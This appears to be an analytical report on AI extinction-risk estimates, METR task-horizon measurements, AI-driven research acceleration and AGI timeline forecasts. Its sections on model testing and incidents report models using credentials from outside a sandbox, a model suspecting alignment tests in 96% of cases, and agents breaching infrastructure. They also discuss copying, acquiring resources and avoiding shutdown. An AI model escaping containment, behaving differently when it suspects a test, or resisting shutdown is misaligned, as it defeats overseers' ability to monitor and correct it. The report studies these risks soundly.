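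The summit's 25% is also not the probability that everyone dies. One person put the probability of extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was much more likely, but not necessarily bad. Another would not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so timelines account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. Everyone's median date for AGI fell between 2027 and 2045, and such a narrow range makes a strong correlation less likely. Still, people who nearly agree that AGI will arrive within twenty years can disagree almost completely about whether humanity will survive it.

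### The same question put to 241 language models

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave AI Impacts' first question word for word to 241 language models from 33 developers. Each model received it five times at every available reasoning setting. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Answers from the researchers AI Impacts surveyed varied five times as much.

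The models' estimates also barely changed when the models reasoned for longer. The estimates are impressively consistent by the usual standards of measurement, but this consistency is very little evidence about the risk, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text that probably include the published surveys. The models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgments.

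Agreement is only reassuring if people, or models, could have made different mistakes. Suppose that N estimates are equally good and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Averaging them is then as accurate as averaging this many independent estimates:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two independent estimates. The same formula applies to people who have read the same articles and heard the same numbers. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,321 researchers who answered the first question are worth about ten independent estimates. A large survey therefore measures researchers' average opinion precisely, but does not give an equally precise estimate of the risk itself.

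In Kauk's results, more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, a pattern that is harder to explain as an echo. The typical estimate rose from 7% among the cheapest models to about 13% among the most expensive. Kauk suggests that stronger models may have some knowledge of what they can do. Differences in training data or in how developers shape the models' answers could also explain the pattern, and nobody has yet tested these explanations against each other.

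### Three statements from autumn 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026) reports his claim that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him and added a numerical estimate. On October 3, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave a much higher estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME.

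| | Outcome | Probability | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | AI "could kill us all" | None given | End of the decade |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | More than 10% | Within ten years |
| Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | About 50% | None given, but actions in the next two to ten years decide it |

Coxon's deadline is about four years away, and Hubinger's is ten. If Hubinger's risk were exactly 10% and the same every year, the risk by the end of 2030 would be about 4%. His own estimate for 2030 would probably be lower, because he called the risk from current models "low". Most of his 10% must therefore come from systems that nobody has built yet.

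Commentators soon dropped these distinctions. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), summarized Hubinger's estimate as more than 10% "this decade", which moves his deadline almost six years earlier. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026), in Fortune, called his estimate close to the 10% from AI Impacts' question about losing control. But that question has no deadline, so the two figures are not comparable.

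Irving's estimate is easy to misread in a similar way. The two to ten years are the period in which people's actions will determine the outcome, but the deaths could come later, so it is not a forecast of a 50% chance of extinction by 2036. Irving says the figure is imprecise and reflects how many basic questions remain open, and sees this uncertainty as a reason to act before anyone settles them. But uncertainty alone doesn't lead to 50%, since someone who thought extinction, permanent disempowerment and a good future equally likely would give extinction a one-in-three chance.

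### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

Hubinger also said that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. This deserves more weight than his 10% estimate, because he is in a good position to know whether such a plan exists and it is awkward to admit that his own employer lacks one. The lack of a plan bears directly on the conditional risk, although a company without a plan in 2026 might have one by the time it needs it.

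His colleague Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said that researchers can only "nudge" AI systems toward better behavior, and that more senior employees are more concerned. Seniority made little difference among the published researchers in AI Impacts' survey. Marks may be right about AI companies, where senior staff see more of the unreleased work, but he was giving his impression, not survey results.

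Some people suspect that such warnings are advertising because they make the product sound powerful. Coxon, who was leaving the industry, denied that this was a marketing stunt. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and few companies want their staff to tell investors that the product might be deadly. But Anthropic has built its reputation on taking the danger seriously, so it may lose less from these statements than another company would. Because these incentives conflict, they don't justify adjusting the estimates in either direction.

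Selection is also a bigger problem with insiders' statements, because an employee who thinks the risk is tiny has no reason to resign over it. The concern does extend beyond a few people. Nolan reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow down automated AI development. But someone could sign that letter whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

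Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, complains that some of the most extreme views of AI risk reached the public because "fear sells". That helps to explain why Coxon's posts spread so far, but it isn't an argument that he is wrong. The Irish Times' *Will AI kill us all?* (2026) says that "the real dangers are not yet clear". Narayanan and Kapoor's case that people can keep powerful AI under control answers Hubinger more directly, because it disputes the conditional risk itself.

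The people who gave these estimates will lose little if they are wrong. FRI rewarded its forecasters for accuracy, but AI Impacts paid respondents whatever they answered, and Hubinger and Irving simply published their estimates. Waiting will also reveal little about which estimates are right. Suppose someone now thinks Hubinger's 10% and a sceptic's 0.1% are equally likely to be the right figure for the next ten years. If humanity is still here in 2036, they should lower their confidence in Hubinger's figure only from 50% to about 47%. Irving's estimate doesn't specify a date by which anyone could check it.

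## Measurements of current AI systems

People can test what current AI systems can do and how they behave, but nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk for years.

### How METR measures task horizons

A model's *task horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR estimates it by giving people and models the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people are professionals with about five years of experience on average, and for most tasks METR averages the times of those who succeed. Each model attempts every task six times.

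METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how a fitted curve turns these results into a single number. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's task horizon is *h* hours, the curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *b* is 1, a model with a task horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 7 hours.

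A 27-hour task horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR times are new to the task, like freelancers on their first day, and someone who already knew the project might need much less time. The horizon therefore does not mean that the model can replace an experienced employee for 27 hours.

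The 50% success rate that defines a task horizon can also mislead, because it averages across tasks. GPT-5 had a task horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So only about a third of these tasks showed the unpredictable failures that worry Narayanan.

### Extending the trend

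From 2019 to 2025, the longest task horizon doubled about every seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On new, harder tasks, public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. The best public model in early 2025 had a horizon of about one hour.

A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the current maximum. Reaching it would take about 2.6 doublings, or about nine and a half months if the trend holds. The table extends the calculation to a working year and shows how much the answer depends on the assumptions.

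| Assumption | One working month (167 hours) | One working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| The same, but requiring 80% success (*b* = 1) | April 2028 | May 2029 |
| Doubling every 7 months, the older trend | June 2028 | July 2030 |

If the faster trend continued, the task horizon would reach about 180 working years by the end of 2030. It is hard to say what a task of that length would be, so the extrapolation is more useful for the next year or two than for the whole decade.

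Errors in the estimated time horizon matter less than errors in its doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could make every time horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the true horizon today is about 12 hours instead of 27, it would reach one working month only about four months later. ErnestScribbler could not test for the bias that would result if METR used stronger people for the harder tasks, as it may have done.

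Doubling the time horizon is not equally difficult at every task length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Models therefore needed little improvement to get from 2 to 30 minutes, so the older part of the trend overstates their progress. This does not account for the recent growth, which took place above 30 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives Claude Sonnet 3.7 a time horizon of 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, 320 minutes, which is a doubling every 3.7 months.

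A bigger problem is the shortage of long tasks. In January 2026, METR's collection had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon of about 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's new tasks help, but checking a month-long horizon properly would mean paying skilled people to work for a month on each task. At the present pace of progress, models might pass that level before anyone had finished measuring it.

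### Benchmarks and everyday research

The trend could continue but matter less than it seems to. A computer can score most of METR's tasks, and developers find it easiest to train models on that kind of work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

For its November update, METR also tried models on messier tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations they designed useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models were "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Models' judgment seems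 to be improving too, but METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

OpenAI has measured how well its agents do work that its own researchers give them. In October 2026, the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Success rates varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

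A 46% success rate at this length implies a task horizon of somewhat under three hours on OpenAI's everyday work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours. The gap looks larger when agents must be more reliable. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that models complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with estimates for the same models based on METR's method. The estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also gives a ratio of 133, but this is probably too high because it relies on an extrapolated 26.7 hours at 80% success, whereas METR's own November maximum of 27 hours is for 50% success.

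Naam's main point still holds, because real research is much harder for AI than the benchmark tasks. But a tenfold gap is only 3.3 doublings, or about a year of progress at the present pace, and a 33-fold gap is about a year and a half. The gap would be a lasting reason for reassurance only if it kept growing.

Naam thinks it is growing, because OpenAI's figure at 80% success rose much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The figures at about 50% look different. If METR's formula applies with *b* = 1, the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months means that the task horizon nearly tripled, doubling every 4.6 months. That is somewhat slower than METR's trend. Neither calculation is very reliable, because researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve. Naam also discusses the objection that some tasks may be impossible as stated. If more than a fifth were,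 no model could reach 80%.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's study of Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, looked at internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They estimated that the pace of research on well-specified tasks had doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

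Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the speed-up at a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The public version of the estimate uses an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

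The index also leaves the shape of the change unclear. The results for public models alone could reflect a single jump in progress, when Anthropic released its first Mythos model, followed by growth at the old pace. The unreleased models that METR saw are hard to reconcile with that pattern. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. A one-time jump plus a moderate acceleration would be less alarming than a doubled rate that keeps rising.

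METR's judgment that AI causes about 80% of the present speed-up is hard for outsiders to assess, because METR relied heavily on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's reason, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was that the information could help other developers. It counts in the judgment's favor that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

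If the estimate is right, AI must be helping individual researchers far more than twofold. Cotra, who is employed at METR but did not work on the assessment, works through the arithmetic in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). AI progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more computing power for training. Suppose better methods normally provide two-thirds of this progress. To double the total while computing power grows at its usual rate, their contribution has to rise from ⅔ to 5/3, which is 2.5 times as much. If they normally provide half, their contribution has to triple.

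Finding better methods takes researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally,

research output = √labor × √computing power

so with the same computing power, tripling the output takes nine times the labor. Cotra allows for uncertainty and uses a range of two to three for the rise in output, which means four to nine times the labor. Later discoveries are harder to make, so the figure needed today may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about twelve times as productive. The match is interesting, but self-reports of productivity are weak evidence, and a different split between labor and computing power would change the answer a lot.

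Cotra points out that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating without more computing power, because experiments may become the bottleneck later. METR saw no sign of such a bottleneck in the coming year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too.

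### How models behave in tests

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks from its models, and METR has reviewed several of them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might take harmful actions on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic called this risk "very low but not negligible".

Assessments remained reassuring in 2026, but METR sometimes criticized the reasoning behind them. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*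 (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for faster AI research.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR calculated from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97.

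Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes tests of the model in a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a computing environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5.2 used files or login credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior from the new model as low.

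However, statements that it might be in a test appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behavior outside tests harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found the same problem in a pre-release version. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, that version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

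A low overall score can't rule out that a model misbehaves often when it doesn't suspect a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and misbehaves in 3% of all runs. If its suspicions make no difference, it would misbehave about 3% of the time in real use as well. If it misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, all the bad behavior comes from the other 4% of runs, and its rate there is 75%. The second case is extreme, and there is no evidence that Mythos 5.2 is like that.

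METR's review of the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 had raised a similar concern by March, according to a summary by the news aggregator PulseAugur. Oversight can also weaken for reasons other than models suspecting that they are being tested. For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for the UK institute about whether people will still be able to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. The institute treats these as separate safeguards, so monitoring might still catch a model that detects an audit and games it.

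### Incidents during testing

In 2026, misbehavior by AI agents also affected real systems. METR investigated how agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has since published its own findings and says it is strengthening its security, monitoring and alignment work. It also published a misalignment report about a July 19 breach of its research infrastructure during evaluations.

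Incidents like these are harder to dismiss than a score from an artificial test, and they show that agents can cross boundaries their developers meant to enforce. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens, because companies run enormous numbers of agents and outsiders don't know how many had a similar opportunity and didn't take it. An agent that breaks rules to finish an assigned task is also quite different from one that seeks power for itself, although Carlsmith's argument requires only that some systems go from the first behavior to the second. Cotra considers the acceleration at Anthropic much more important evidence about AI risk than the Hugging Face attack.

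### Has anyone shown dangerous autonomy?

The best crux from FRI's adversarial collaboration was whether leading models would be found able to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. None of the results above shows that they can. METR's agreement that the July models posed a low risk is evidence against it, at least for those models.

AI systems do have some of the skills they would need to survive on their own, though. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The network had no active defenders, the institute had turned off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. To survive on its own, a system would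 have to break into defended networks, pay for computers or steal the use of them, and keep going for months while people looked for it, so this result does not show that either model could do so.

The sceptics have not yet seen the evidence they said would change their views, but their forecasts look less plausible than they did in 2023. The median sceptic gave a 1% chance of such evidence being found by 2030. That now seems too low, because four years remain, the task horizon of AI systems doubles several times a year, and real incidents have occurred during testing.

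### Low risk today and risk in 2028

Companies that rate the risk from their current models as low usually argue that the models couldn't cause a catastrophe even if they tried, or that they could but aren't inclined to. Inability is easier to establish, because a model that can't complete a week's work unsupervised probably can't run a long, secret campaign against its developers either.

That reason weakens as models improve. At METR's current rate, the task horizon would double 6.7 times in two years, growing about 100-fold from 27 hours to roughly 16 working months. If the older trend of one doubling every seven months is the real one, the horizon would grow about 11-fold. Either way, a safety case for 2028 would have to depend more on the models' inclinations and on people's ability to stop them. Evidence about inclinations comes largely from behavioral tests, which become harder to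 interpret if models recognize that they are being tested.

Even a sound assessment can go out of date quickly. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report in November, but the verdict of low risk applied to models that existed on July 15. By early December, the trend implied more than one further doubling. Companies also use unreleased models more capable than any the public can test. In its 2025 report, Anthropic extended its conclusion to future models only within a stated scope.

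None of this makes a catastrophe in 2028 likely. Alignment methods and monitoring may improve along with capability, and the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox tests may reflect real progress.

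## Forecasts of when advanced AI arrives, and their record

Extending METR's trend gives a date for when AI will reach a given task horizon, but nobody knows what task horizon an AI system needs to transform civilization or escape human control. Some forecasters instead try to predict directly when that kind of AI will arrive. Their estimates range from next year to the next century, and a single person's estimate can cover most of that range.

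### How to read one forecaster's curve

Kokotajlo publishes his full probability distribution for when AI will match or beat the top human experts at nearly every kind of mental work. Ord's essay for Forethought describes the distribution as of early 2026. The most likely year, or *mode*, was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. His *median*, the date by which he gave it an even chance of arriving, was 2030. His *80% interval*, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability, ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

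The mode comes before the median because the curve rises quickly to a peak and then has a long tail. It has this shape because AI can't arrive before today but could arrive very late. Ord also splits the probability across American presidential terms. The last column below is calculated from his figures.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance if it has not arrived before |
|---|---|---|
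| Until January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | – |

If no such AI exists by January 2029, Kokotajlo would have to drop the 28% probability he had placed on earlier dates. Half of the remaining 72% lies before about January 2033, so his median would move from 2030 to 2033, even if he had learned nothing except that the AI hadn't arrived yet. A forecaster whose predicted date keeps moving later may therefore be reasoning correctly.

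Comparing a forecaster's old mode with a newer median can make the forecast seem to have changed more than it did. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists several newspapers that made this comparison with the group's forecasts. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of less than three years.

### Where the forecasts stand

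Kokotajlo has since moved his dates earlier again. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its medians for this kind of AI about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI's programming ability had improved faster than expected. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) recorded in July, he gave the end of 2028 as his median date for full automation of AI research. By late November he thought it slightly more likely than not to happen in 2027.

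He gave the November figure in a conversation with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, hosted by Patel (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. They disagree mainly about a *software-only singularity*, in which AI systems improve AI so efficiently that progress speeds up enormously without more computing power. Erdil thinks this has a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Weighting their estimates equally gives about one in three. Comparing only their medians makes the disagreement look larger, because Erdil's median doesn't show how much probability he places on the next few years.

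Ord's own curve has the same shape as Kokotajlo's but is much wider. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. These figures imply a yearly chance of arrival of about 3.5% for the first three years, about 6% from then until 2038, and less than 2% after that.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2026 | AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038; 80% interval of 3 to 100 years |
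| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | AI that matches or beats the top human experts at nearly every kind of mental work | Median 2030; 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 |

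The definitions explain some of the differences. AI could automate AI research years before it automates everything else, and Ord requires visible effects on the world as well as ability. But Patel's standard, matching the best experts in every field, is also very demanding, and Patel's date is still earlier than Ord's, so the two seem to disagree about the pace of progress.

Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers in as little as a couple of months. He used to wonder why language models that knew so much did not make discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields, but they now do so in mathematics. He expects this to matter even more in AI research, where developers mainly want methods that improve training, whether or not anyone understands why they work. For example,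 a friend of his who works in AI thinks people could have invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, two years earlier by combining existing ideas.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work, because current models can't learn on the job as people do. But he no longer thinks AI needs that ability before it can speed up AI research. His forecast moved this far in three months, so it could easily move again.

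Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argues that this kind of lasting disagreement among well-informed people is a reason to spread probability over a broad range of dates. Anyone confident in a narrow range must think that nearly all the others see things less clearly. This is a good argument if the forecasters are about equally reliable. If some had a much better record, it would make sense to give their dates more weight and accept a narrower range.

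### Dates that came too early

In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as an early example of dating a singularity. The day has passed uneventfully. Population growth had been accelerating for centuries, but it began to slow within a decade or so of the forecast.

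Some computer scientists have also expected human-level machines far too soon. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. About 18% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, and another 19% chose 50 years, or by 2022. At a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College, 5% of respondents thought machines might be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence within ten years. But 82% said it would take more than 50 years or never happen, which now looks much too pessimistic.

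Lists of failed predictions like these can mislead, because until human-level AI arrives, a forecast of its date can be proved too early but not too late. We already know that a forecast of 1992 was wrong, but one of 2150 can't yet be shown to be wrong, even if the right answer is 2028. Evidence that forecasters underestimate the speed of progress has to come from smaller milestones that AI has already reached, or from how forecasters revise their dates.

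Some recent forecasts also look too early. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true. That date is still a few months away, but the prediction will probably prove wrong, because OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the research tasks that take a person two to four hours.

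Formal models can also give dates that are too early. The model published with *AI 2027* gave Lifland a date of December 2028 for a superhuman coder. He suspected the model was missing something and used 2030 instead. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August 2026, he said 2030 still looked more accurate.

### The move toward earlier dates

Müller and Bostrom also ran their own survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to about 550 people, including participants at two sets of AI conferences, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited AI authors. They asked when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science, and 170 people replied.

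The median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. The mean 50% date was later, 2081, because a few people gave extremely late dates and nobody could choose a year before 2012. The median answer implied a 90% chance that such machines would not exist by 2022, so their absence then doesn't count against the survey.

The respondents were also unsure how anyone would build such machines, which made it hard to predict when they would arrive. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches would contribute most, allowing several answers, 48% picked cognitive science and 40% picked artificial neural networks, on which today's leading systems are based. About 18% said that no method would ever contribute.

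Later surveys used different definitions, so their dates are not directly comparable. But AI Impacts asked the same question in 2022 and 2023, and the forecast date moved 13 years earlier, which Ord calculates shortened the expected wait by about 30%. The combined forecast's 80% interval still stretched from years to centuries.

Forecasters outside the field revised their estimates more. On Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, it took five years for the average expected wait for AGI to fall from about 50 years to about 5, according to a graph by the careers organization 80,000 Hours that Ord reproduces. Five years of that drop came from the passing of time, so the expected date moved about 40 years earlier.

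As a result, "long" timelines are now shorter than they used to be. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, whom Ord cites, recalls that before ChatGPT, people with short timelines expected advanced AI in 10 to 20 years, while people with long timelines did not expect it within 30 years, and perhaps not this century. Many who still defend long timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, which used to be the short view. Erdil, for example, told Patel in April 2025 that AGI would take another three decades, but his median forecast for full automation is now less than 14 years away.

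### Were the earlier forecasts too slow?

A revised forecast doesn't prove that the old one was wrong, because the new one could be the mistake. The best evidence comes from questions that have been settled. For example, AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, years before either group in FRI's 2022 tournament expected it. This was a precise, short-range question, the kind superforecasters are best at.

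AI Impacts' respondents made a similar mistake. According to a comment on *The case for AGI by 2030*, they predicted in 2023 that AI would not be able to write simple Python code until 2025, though it probably already could. People who underestimate what AI can already do are unlikely to predict its future pace well. In July 2022 Lifland, a leading forecaster, wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated progress" on two tests of AI, one in mathematics and one covering many academic subjects.

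People's revisions to their dates offer further evidence. The AI Futures Project has collected Kokotajlo's and Lifland's past median dates for AGI. The 2018 figure is a rough reconstruction, and the April 2026 dates are the January dates minus a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
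| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Between 2021 and April 2025, Lifland revised his forecast five times in a row toward earlier dates. Someone who takes full account of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way their next revision will go. If each direction were equally likely, five revisions in a row toward earlier dates would have a 1 in 32 chance. The chance should be even lower, because time passing without advanced AI arriving pushes the median date later. But the revisions were not entirely independent, since a few surprises such as GPT-4 probably influenced more than one of them.

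Wiblin (2026) recalls that timelines shortened in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first models trained to reason at length before answering. In the second half of the year, they grew longer than they had been before those models, and in 2026 they shortened again. Some forecasters seem to have overreacted at least once, because they can't all have been right to move so far in both directions within eighteen months.

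Kokotajlo has a fairly good record over short periods. In 2021 he wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. Four years later, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged that it could pass for a garbled but reasonable history of the period. Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so his praise is not independent. But OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote the story, which suggests that others were impressed too.

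In his interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo says that people have a terrible record of predicting that AI is about to hit a wall, because AI has got past every barrier they named within a couple of years. His claim is too strong if those barriers include unreliability, which is still a problem for businesses. But many specific claims about what language models would never do were proved wrong that quickly.

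Forecasters have made errors in both directions, though in recent years they have more often underestimated the pace of progress. Subtracting a fixed number of years from every current forecast wouldn't reliably correct for this, because many people have already moved their dates in response, and those who moved furthest may now be too early. The size of the revisions is more useful as a guide to how uncertain the date is. Several careful forecasters have changed their medians by decades within five years, so it would be surprising if anyone now knew the date to within two or three years.

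### Could better data settle the date?

Part of the uncertainty comes from poor measurement. The simplest method in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. If U is the uplift today and U − 1 doubles every D months, the wait for an Automated Coder is

D × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)]

where U* is the uplift at which a company would choose the AI over its human programmers. Kokotajlo's median for U* is 20. The table counts from August 2026 and changes only the estimates of how things stand today.

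| Uplift today | Doubling time of U − 1 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 4, from a survey of Anthropic staff | 3.5 months | Spring 2027 |
| 2, Kokotajlo's median | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

Better measurements of today's engineers could remove much of this three-year spread, but they couldn't show that the growth will stay exponential or that 20 is the right threshold, since nobody has seen a company reach it.

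Kokotajlo also extrapolated from task horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and was struck that all three methods gave nearly the same date. The agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he chose the inputs for each method, and he and his co-authors acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased toward confirming their existing views.

According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, another year of evidence should on average reduce the uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive, but could increase it if advanced AI came to look further away. The probability would then be spread over more distant years, when computing power and the research workforce are likely to grow more slowly.

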